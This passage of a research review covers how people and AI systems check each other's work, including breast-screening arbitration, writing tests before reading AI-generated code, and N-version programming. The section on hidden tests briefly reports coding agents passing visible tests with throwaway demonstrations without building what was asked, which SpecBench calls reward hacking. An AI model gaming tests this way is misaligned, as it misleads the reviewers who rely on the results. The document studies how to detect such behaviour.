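The 34% is partly an estimate, because people in four of the datasets answered only once. For those datasets, Berger and colleagues inferred how much advice people adopted by comparing an advised group with an unaided one. Where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, the researchers set the adoption rate to zero, which lowers the average even though there was no disagreement to resolve. These estimates affect their explanation of the tree's advantage but not the advantage itself, which they calculated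 directly from the final answers.

The tree also used more labour, with 1.20 to 1.49 people per case compared with one in the adviser arrangement. A comparison using the same amount of labour would let some advised people consult a colleague too, for instance whenever they still disagreed with the AI. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the tree's advantage comes from keeping the judgements separate and how much from adding a second person.

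### Tie-breakers in breast screening

The simulation's tie-breakers had judged ordinary cases without knowing that anyone disagreed about them. Breast screening in Britain's National Health Service provides evidence from real tie-breakers. Two readers normally judge each mammogram, and others arbitrate if the two disagree. Replacing the second reader with an AI makes this process similar to a hybrid confirmation tree.

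*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the past mammograms of 45,602 women at two London centres. The study combined the first reader's original decision with an AI's, and 22 readers arbitrated in pairs. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, as in the tree, while the other arbitrated every case in which the first reader or the AI had recommended recalling the woman for further tests.

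Accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. The AI arrangement found 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. Both detection rates are low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which no reader could have been expected to see.

Ordinary readings fell by 46%, after allowing for mammograms the AI could not process, but arbitrations rose by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports 60% more arbitration readings but 32% less reading time overall. These savings are relative to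 two readers per mammogram. A clinic that now uses one reader would need more staff time. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations from past data may underestimate how often people and AI disagree in practice.

The arbitrators removed most of the false alarms but also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Eighty of these cancers were found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. The reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later caused symptoms, but only 9% were still flagged after arbitration. The arbitrators sometimes had reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's location was known.

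The arbitrators rated the AI's assessments, so they had evidently seen them. The study therefore does not show how arbitrators would have judged the same mammograms blind. They were dissatisfied with 87% of the AI's assessments of the cancers they overruled, compared with 48% across all arbitrated cases in the AI arrangement.

In the live screening trial *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, neither the first two readers nor the third reader who settled their disagreements saw the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers examined it again with the suspicious areas marked. This order protects the first decision from the AI's influence, but the senior readers know that the AI flagged the mammogram and that their colleagues decided against recall.

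## Writing specifications and tests before reading AI-generated code

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person works out a complete answer before anyone compares it with the AI's. For code, this would mean writing the whole program by hand, so the AI would save no work. Instead, before reading the AI's code, the programmer can write a much shorter statement of what the program should do. This can be a specification, which describes the behaviour in general terms, or a test, which checks a single case by running the program on a chosen input and comparing the result with an expected one. The expected result is a judgement, and it is independent of the code only if the programmer reached it without using the code.

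### A function that counts days of leave

Suppose an employer asks an AI for "a function that returns the number of days of leave between two dates". The request is ambiguous, because "between" may or may not include the last day and nothing is said about weekends. The AI writes:

```
def leave_days(first, last):
    return (last - first).days
```

An employee who is away from Monday 2 March 2026 to Friday 6 March takes five days of leave, but the function returns 4 because it subtracts the first date from the last. The code looks plausible because subtracting dates is a common way to count days.

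A programmer who reads the code first can easily follow its logic, calculate 6 − 2 = 4 and write a test that expects 4, while one who has only the request has to think about an employee's week.

| Leave | Source of the expected result | Expected | Function returns | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 to Friday 6 March | The code | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| Monday 2 to Friday 6 March | The request | 5 | 4 | Fails |
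| Wednesday 4 March only | The request | 1 | 0 | Fails |
| Friday 6 to Monday 9 March | The request | 2 or 4, depending on weekends | 3 | Fails either way |

The first test is harmful because it will fail if someone later corrects the function, making the correction look like a mistake. The last test is useful even before anyone runs it, because the programmer cannot fill in the expected result without asking the employer whether weekends count.

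Tests that a programmer saves before opening the code record an independent judgement, like the notes a fingerprint examiner makes before seeing a suspect's print. If the programmer later finds that a test was wrong, they should document the correction. Otherwise it is tempting to fix a failing test by editing the expected result to match the code.

### Tests that repeat the bug

AI models also copy errors when they write tests from code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 methods, or small units of code, from open-source Java projects. Each method had a real bug that its developers later fixed, so the researchers could run every test on both versions. A test enforces the bug if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and finds the bug if the results are reversed.

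One of the methods was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters. The buggy version treated them as unequal when the program stored them in different formats. A model that read this version wrote a test that passed only if the method treated such texts as unequal.

The researchers also had the models write a description of what each method was meant to do, and then generate tests from the description.

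| What the model saw when writing tests | Methods with a test that enforces the bug | Methods with a test that finds the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 20% | 14% |
| Buggy code and description | 19% | 16% |
| Description only | 15% | 23% |
| Neither | 9% | 17% |

Adding a description helped little while the code was still visible. Hiding the code and keeping the description helped much more, even though the model had written the description after reading the buggy code and sometimes copied the bug into it. When the models had neither the code nor the description, only the method's name, its inputs and some surrounding code, they still caught bugs in more methods than when they could read the faulty code.

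Most tests neither enforced nor found a bug. When the models were given buggy code, 3.8% of their tests enforced the bug and 3.0% found it. When they were given the fixed code, 0.5% enforced the bug and 8.5% found it. Nobody has the fixed code in practice, but the comparison shows how strongly the bug influenced the tests. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from fixed code also tended to write the most bug-enforcing tests from buggy code. These models date from 2025, but the pattern gives little reason to expect that greater skill at reading code alone will solve the problem.

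Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed such tests over time in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They inserted artificial faults into 145 past changes to three large Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the model's tests enforced the fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The model received no description of the change's purpose, so it had little besides the code to work from.

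Existing tools treat the code they are testing as correct and keep only the tests that pass on it, so they would have discarded even the few tests that revealed a fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) is more favourable to AI. It compared human-written tests with those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote while building a program over several weeks, and found the AI's tests no weaker on four measures. The study mainly examines whether tests would catch errors introduced by later changes. A test can catch those errors and still require behaviour that was wrong from the start.

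Coverage, a common measure of test quality, is the share of the code that the tests run. It does not reveal the problem either, because the leave test that expects 4 still runs all of the code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) concludes that coverage of buggy code does not necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect the bug.

### Test-first development by people

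Programmers wrote tests first long before AI could write code. In test-driven development, they write a test that fails, add just enough code to make it pass, tidy the code and repeat, usually in cycles of five to ten minutes.

The evidence that writing tests first helps is modest. In *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, Rafique and Misic combined 27 studies and found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. In industrial studies, the quality improvement and productivity loss were both much larger. Among academic studies, quality improved more when the test-first group also put substantially more effort into testing, so part of the benefit may come from testing more.

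*A family of experiments on test driven development* pooled 12 later experiments and found that people new to the method wrote slightly better code when they tested after each small step instead of before it. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) analysed 82 programming sessions by 39 professionals. The order of testing and coding made no important difference, but short, steady steps were associated with better quality and productivity. The researchers observed these habits rather than assigning them, so other differences between the programmers could explain the result.

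These studies may have little bearing on reviewing AI code, because the same person wrote both the tests and the code. Someone who thinks that Monday to Friday is four days will put that mistake into both, whichever they write first. When an AI writes the code, the programmer's tests can be independent of it, but only if the programmer writes them before reading it. Few researchers have tested this directly. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026), the plan for an experiment in which people refine tests before an AI writes the code, notes that the user's role in this process has received little study.

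### Confirming tests before seeing the code

The closest existing experiment uses tests that the AI writes and a person checks. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder, which works as follows:

1. The user describes a function, and the AI writes several candidate programs and tests without showing the programs.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks a test that divides the programs as evenly as possible.
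3. The user says whether the test's expected result is right.
4. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer. It may ask about further tests before it shows the remaining programs.

To rank a test, TiCoder counts the programs that pass and those that fail, then divides the smaller count by the larger. A test that three of five programs pass scores 2/3, and one that all five pass scores 0. This ranking avoids wasting the user's time, but it makes TiCoder least likely to present a case to the user when every program makes the same mistake on it.

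Fifteen programmers each did three small tasks, one with each version of the assistant. Every task started with four faulty programs written by an AI and one correct program that the researchers took from a standard set of programming problems. Participants had to decide whether any program on their list was correct and, if so, which one.

| Outcome | Saw all five programs, no tests | Confirmed or rejected expected results first | Supplied expected results first |
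|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the one from 40% to 64% was not. Both versions with tests significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

Part of the gain probably came from having fewer programs to read, since the researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two wrong ones. The sample was also small and not very representative of industry. Nine of the fifteen participants worked in academia, although *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes them as professional developers.

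In one task, participants did better when they confirmed a proposed answer than when they supplied their own. The function had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0, so the right answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, while half of those who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. The proposal was right, though, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed the mistake if the AI had proposed 3. But in another task, both proposed results were wrong, and all the participants who saw them rejected them.

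When a reviewer confirms a result the AI has proposed, the workflow is AI-first, even though the code is hidden. It is human-first only if the reviewer supplies the result. As with doctors' diagnoses, people who answer first avoid the AI's influence but lose its help.

### Who should write the tests

| Author of the tests | Can the code influence them? | Errors the tests and the code may share |
|---|---|---|
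| A person who has not read the code | No | Misreadings of the request that people and AI both make |
| The model that wrote the code, afterwards | Yes | Its own misreadings, and any slip in the code |
| A different model that reads the code | Yes | Any slip in the code, and misreadings common to many models |
| A model that sees only the request | No | Misreadings common to many models, or all its own if it also wrote the code |

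Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code by themselves, often write tests for their own work, but these tests seem to add little. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared models on 500 real software issues. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When they changed four models' instructions to encourage or discourage new tests, the number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which could be due to chance. The agents did not always follow the instructions, which would make any effect harder to see. Their test files contained more commands to display values than checks that values were right, so the agents may have used these files largely to explore the code.

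Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* that tests written by a smaller open model accepted 30% of incorrect repairs. The typical test contained no checks. The researchers then trained the model by rewarding tests that detected incorrect repairs, and the share of incorrect repairs its tests accepted fell to 12.6%. The tests also accepted more of the correct repairs, so they had not simply become stricter. The repairs came from several models, so these figures do not show how much worse a model is at checking its own work.

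A useful check on any test for a bug fix, described in the same paper, is to run it with and without the fix. A test that passes both times is no evidence that the fix does anything. The search procedure that included this check solved 52.8% of the issues, compared with 46.8% for eight independent attempts by the agent, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

A different model does not help much if it reads the same code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen measured the probability that three models assigned to tests written by models from other developers. All three assigned bug-enforcing tests a higher probability after reading the buggy code than after reading the fixed code, so the bug influenced them in the same direction.

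A model given only the request avoids this influence. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results for ten real bugs from plain-language requirements, without seeing the code. Their answers matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program. However, the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the buggy code with its fix, so it described exactly the behaviour that mattered, which real requests seldom do.

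Even when the code is hidden from the test's author, the code and the test can share errors that have a common cause. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, had the same model write a repair and, separately, a test based on the issue and the original code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 repairs passed the model's own test, but 50 of them (22%) failed the tests the project's developers had written. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. The model wrote the test without seeing the repair, so the repair cannot have influenced the test. The model may have misread the issue the same way twice, or its tests may have covered too little. The study did not separate these explanations.

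This is a reason to be cautious about systems such as *TDD-Agent* (2026), which requires an agent to submit its tests before it writes any code. The order prevents the code from influencing those first tests, but the same model still interprets the request when writing both. A person could check the expected results before the agent writes the code, when there is only a short list to read.

### Tests the AI cannot see

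A programmer who has written tests must also decide whether to show them to the model that writes the code. Showing them makes the request clearer, but a model that works until every test passes can do so without doing what the user wanted, for example by handling only the cases in the tests. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests sometimes passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the requested library unused or missing.

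Programmers can therefore keep some tests hidden from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 large programming tasks, using visible tests of each feature and hidden tests of combinations of features that the specification already required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones, and the gap tended to be larger for longer programs. The paper calls this gap reward hacking, but an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would produce it too. In either case, the visible results would have misled a reviewer who relied on them.

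*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) keeps 30% to 60% of its tests hidden, including reworded versions of visible tests and cases exactly at a boundary. For the leave function, a programmer might show the AI the Monday-to-Friday test and hide the single-day one. When a hidden test fails in everyday use, the procedure makes it visible and the AI tries again. That test is then no longer an independent check, so the team needs new hidden ones.

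Hiding tests gives the model less help with fixing its mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues let Claude revise repairs that had failed its own tests. When they showed it the test and other details, 22 revised repairs passed, of which 8 also passed the developers' tests. When they told it only whether the repair had passed, 14 passed, of which 6 also passed the developers' tests. Hiding the details removed more wrong repairs than right ones, but more than half of those that passed were still wrong.

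### When the specification is wrong

Tests written from a request can be wrong if the programmer misunderstands the request. Suppose the employer does not count weekends as leave, but the programmer assumes that it does and writes a test that expects 4 days for leave from Friday to Monday. The AI changes its function to add 1 to the result, and every test passes. Employees now lose two extra days of leave whenever their time off spans a weekend. The code and the tests follow the same wrong specification, so there is no disagreement between them for the programmer to investigate.

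A mistake in a test can also eliminate good code. In TiCoder, one wrong answer from the user removes every correct program from the list, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about.

Even correct tests check only some of what a program does. Ahmed and colleagues let the models work from the developers' own tests. Among the repairs that passed those tests, 6% of Claude's and 11% of GPT-4o's broke something else in the program. This setup was close to ideal test-first development, but Claude solved only 14 more of the 449 issues than before.

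A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for all possible inputs, but the proof doesn't show that the specification is right. If the specification defines the days of leave as the last date minus the first, a computer can verify that the AI's original function meets it for all dates, and the function will still count one day too few. A person has to judge whether the specification describes what the employer wants. This is easier if the specification includes a few worked cases, because an employer who could not evaluate a formula would probably notice a five-day holiday counted as four.

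### Time and acceptance

Writing tests first takes time before there is any code. The TiCoder experiment found no overall increase in time, but its participants did not have to invent any tests, and the functions were only a few lines long. Productivity losses in industrial studies of test-driven development suggest that writing tests first may take more time in real projects. Having a model write tests from a description takes only one extra request, although someone still has to check the expected results.

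Most participants preferred TiCoder to the ordinary assistant, according to *Intent Formalization*. Developers may be less keen when they have to write the tests themselves. In the 12 pooled experiments, quality fell more for professionals than for students when they switched to test-driven development, and the researchers suggest that the professionals may have been more resistant to change and less motivated. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), which examined what open-source developers had disclosed about their use of AI, did not confirm earlier reports that developers use it for test-driven development, though some may use it this way without disclosing it.

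## Reviewers with different knowledge or different questions

A programmer who hasn't seen an AI's code can still misread the request in the same way as the AI. To reduce such shared errors, a team can look for a reviewer who is less likely to make the AI's mistakes because they know different things or are answering a different question. A payroll clerk, for example, is more likely than a second programmer to know how an employer counts leave.

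### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

In 1978, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the versions vote on each output. If the versions fail independently, two out of three will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more.

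Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Working separately kept the students from influencing each other, but they still had to solve the same problem. When the researchers asked which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. One of these parts was deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' understanding of geometry, not the specification, which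 they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

More varied backgrounds did not prevent programmers from making the same mistakes. The shared faults Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. About half of all faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that compilers and tests catch unusual slips more easily, leaving the mistakes people tend to share. If the same is true of AI output, the errors that survive earlier checks may be the ones a typical reviewer would also miss.

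Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents built on 23 models. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Twenty-one programs failed at least once. Of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 pairs the two programs came from different agent systems. The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. The programs had to use the smallest circle that contains three points, but many used the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points are nearly in line.

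Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and two better programs can easily outvote it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million if the programs had failed independently.

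### Reading as a user, a designer or a tester

Reviewers can also do different tasks with the same material. In perspective-based reading, a method for finding defects in software documents, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document later. The tester writes tests for each requirement, the designer sketches the program and the user drafts a manual. Each also answers a list of questions. The tester, for instance, checks whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result. The different roles are meant to help each reviewer find defects the others miss.

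Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), tried the method with professional developers at NASA, 12 in a pilot and 14 in a second run. The developers reviewed requirements documents with planted defects in their usual way, then learned one perspective and applied it to other documents. The researchers combined the individual results into simulated teams of three and counted the defects that at least one member had found.

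| Run and type of document | Usual method | One reader per perspective | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| Second run, general | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| Second run, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

Everyone used their usual method first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It is also unclear whether the perspectives led people to find different defects or just to read more carefully. On the general documents in the second run, individuals found 24.6% of the defects with their usual method and 32.1% with a perspective. With either method, teams found just under twice as many defects as their average member, so much of the teams' improvement came from each person finding more.

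Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested whether reviewers using different perspectives find different defects. They assigned ten master's students to each of the three perspectives and found no significant difference between the groups in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them or which ones. When one group found a defect, the others tended to find it too.

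Regnell and colleagues argue that 30 students were enough, because in simulations their statistical test reliably detected differences of more than 30 percentage points in the chance of finding a defect. But the students found only about 25% of the defects on average, so a 30-point difference would be very large. The test could have missed a perspective that was noticeably better at finding its own kind of defect.

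The same paper summarises nine earlier experiments on perspective-based reading and a related method in which each reader looks for particular classes of defect. Five favoured the structured methods, one was inconclusive and three found no advantage, though one of those three only compared two versions of perspective-based reading with each other. Such a tally doesn't show the size of the effect. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, describes this as a common weakness of research summaries in software engineering.

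The best evidence that different questions uncover different errors comes from the related method of having each reader look for particular classes of defect. In an experiment in Maryland, readers who did this found more of those defects than other readers did, and about as many of the rest. A replication with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies confirmed this, but one with 30 participants in Bari did not. A team reviewing AI output might therefore do better to give each reviewer a specific kind of error to look for than to ask reviewers to imagine being a user or a tester.

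### Physicians and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, studied reviewers whose knowledge comes from very different sources. They used 2,133 written medical cases with 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had submitted to an online platform, and gave the same cases to five language models from 2023 and 2024, whose answers the physicians did not see. Each physician or model could rank several possible diagnoses. A diagnosis got one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate the source had been on other cases, then added up the scores.

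Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding a single physician still improved every model's results, and adding a model to a group of physicians nearly always helped. Adding either of the two best models improved a group more than adding another physician did. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to people and models making different kinds of errors, though physicians and models often missed the same cases. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's misses and a model's.

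When a physician and a model were both wrong, they ranked the same wrong diagnosis first less often than two models did. The medical vocabulary used in the study contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ from each other, while right ones get points from several sources. This protection is absent for yes-or-no questions, where any two wrong answers are the same.

The gains may be smaller in practice. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvements they reported as an upper bound. Adding a physician also helped the most accurate model least, so physicians might add less to today's much stronger models.

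### What a second AI adds

A second model costs far less than a second physician. In Zöller and colleagues' study, the five models together were more likely than any one of them to include the right diagnosis in their top five, but they ranked it first only about as often as the best single model. Another model may therefore be more useful for suggesting possibilities than for confirming an answer. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. Tan and colleagues found the same problem when models judged photographs, and the coding agents from different developers also shared mistakes.

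This makes agreement between models hard to interpret. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are all right on 34.3% of questions and all wrong on 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If the three are effectively copies of one another, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. A person who sees three matching answers can't tell whether the advisers' errors are independent.

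Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to such agreement. They had 260 online workers each make 50 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. The AIs were simple decision trees, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by a language model. All the trees for a task were trained on the same 500 cases, but the researchers chose trees that often disagreed.

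Having three advisers instead of one raised participants' average accuracy from about 71% to 74% when they predicted people's incomes, and their median accuracy from 64% to 68% when they predicted whether someone would want a second date. It did not significantly improve predictions of reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the tasks.

Unanimous advice was persuasive even when it was wrong. The table shows how often people with three AI advisers kept a correct answer when two or all three of the advisers were wrong.

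| Prediction | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 32% | 65% |

People were also more likely to correct their own mistakes when all three AIs were right, and because a unanimous panel was usually right, following it was usually sensible. The researchers did not control when the AIs agreed, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways. Still, a single dissenting AI seems to have made people more willing to trust their own judgement. More disagreement did not always help. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

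### When a less accurate reviewer is worth having

A reviewer chosen for being different may also be wrong more often. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A team can hire a reviewer whose background is similar to that of the people whose work trained the AI, or a less accurate reviewer from another field. Neither would see the AI's answers.

| | Similar reviewer | Different reviewer |
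|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| Correlation with the AI's errors (r) | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| AI errors caught | 30 | 60 |
| Right AI answers disputed | 80 | 210 |
| Disagreements to settle | 110 | 270 |

The different reviewer catches twice as many of the AI's errors but also disputes many more of its right answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who settles the disagreements. If that person is right on a share s of them, the number of correct final answers is

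similar reviewer: 820 + 110s

different reviewer: 690 + 270s

where 820 and 690 are the questions that the AI and the reviewer both got right. The two totals are equal when s is about 0.81. If the person settling disagreements is right 90% of the time, the different reviewer leads to 933 correct answers and the similar one to 919. At 70%, the figures are 879 and 897, both worse than the 900 the AI got right alone. A weak tie-breaker can thus waste the benefit of a different reviewer, much as Berger and colleagues found for the hybrid confirmation tree.

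The different reviewer can still be the better choice below 81% if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as a missed cancer might compared with an unnecessary second scan. Zöller and colleagues limited the harm from less accurate members by giving their answers less weight.

A test of overall accuracy would favour the similar reviewer, who scores ten points higher. To find out which reviewer catches more of the AI's errors, the team would have to test both on questions the AI is known to have got wrong, mixed with questions it got right so that neither candidate could do well by disputing everything.

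## When the AI is more accurate than its reviewers

Independent reviewers don't copy the AI's mistakes, but they still make their own. Suppose an AI is right on 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a blind reviewer, whose errors are independent of the AI's, is right on 80% of them. The reviewer disputes 8 of the AI's 10 errors, but also 198 of its right answers. If the reviewer's answer is always final, accuracy falls from 99% to 80%. A reviewer who copied the AI would keep accuracy at 99% but catch none of its errors.

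### How good the AI can be before people make it worse

In the hybrid confirmation tree, where a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI, the AI's answer is overruled only when both people contradict it. Let m be the AI's accuracy and p each person's. If all errors are independent, two people correct an AI error in a share (1−m)p² of cases and overrule a right answer in a share m(1−p)². The tree is therefore more accurate than the AI alone when

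(1−m)p² > m(1−p)²

which rearranges to

m/(1−m) < (p/(1−p))²

The AI's odds of being right must be below the square of a person's odds. Someone who is right 70% of the time has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The square is 5.44, which corresponds to an AI accuracy of 5.44/6.44, or about 84.5%. For people who are right 80% of the time, the limit is about 94%.

| AI alone | Tree, people 70% accurate | Tree, people 80% accurate |
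|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80.5% | 88.0% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 92.8% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| 99% | 90.6% | 95.7% |

The tree cannot be more than 91% accurate with the less accurate people, however good the AI becomes, because both people are wrong on the same 9% of cases.

The limit is even lower when people use the AI as an adviser. Berger and colleagues found that people adopt, on average, 34% of the right advice that contradicts them and 20% of the wrong advice. At those rates, people who are 70% accurate on their own end up more accurate than the AI only if it is right less than about 74% of the time.

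Shared causes of error lower the limit for the tree too. In the earlier example, people were right on 75% of the cases the AI got right and 50% of those it got wrong, which lowers the limit from 84.5% to 80%. This helps to explain why the AI alone beat the tree in all six datasets of the companion paper by Berger and colleagues, even in predicting rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person. In their simulations, when people's errors correlated strongly with each other's and with the AI's, the tree never beat both the AI and a vote of three people at any combination of human and AI accuracy.

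### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Most experiments have tested people who receive AI advice rather than people who judge separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. The study measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation and corrected for small samples.

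| Comparison | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both mainly where people were better than the AI to begin with. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, including two on which the AI was right 73% of the time. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest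 that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this directly.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

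Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it suggests asking which cases people should judge at all.

### Which cases to leave to people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a way to answer that question for yes-or-no tasks. Suppose an AI gives a probability x that a statement is true, and its probabilities are calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. Anyone who follows the AI is then right with probability x or 1−x, whichever is larger. The paper compares this with V(x), the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The AI should decide if V(x) is lower, and a person should decide if it is higher.

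They estimated V(x) in an online fact-checking experiment in July 2024. Each of 1,501 participants judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia and saw a probability from GPT-4o, which was a leading OpenAI model at the time and had no web access. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw x, V(x) |
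|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI when its probability was between about 33% and 69%, and did worse than it outside that range.

The shape of V(x) also determines whether to show people the AI's exact probability. Suppose half of a batch of statements have a probability of 24% and half have 81%. According to the table, people who see these numbers would be right about 76% of the time on average. If they saw only the batch's average of 52.5%, they would be right about 63% of the time. Showing the exact probability is better whenever V(x) is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl, and the estimated curve was approximately convex. But the curve was fairly flat between 33% and 69%, so the researchers predicted that showing the probability would add little there.

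### Five policies compared
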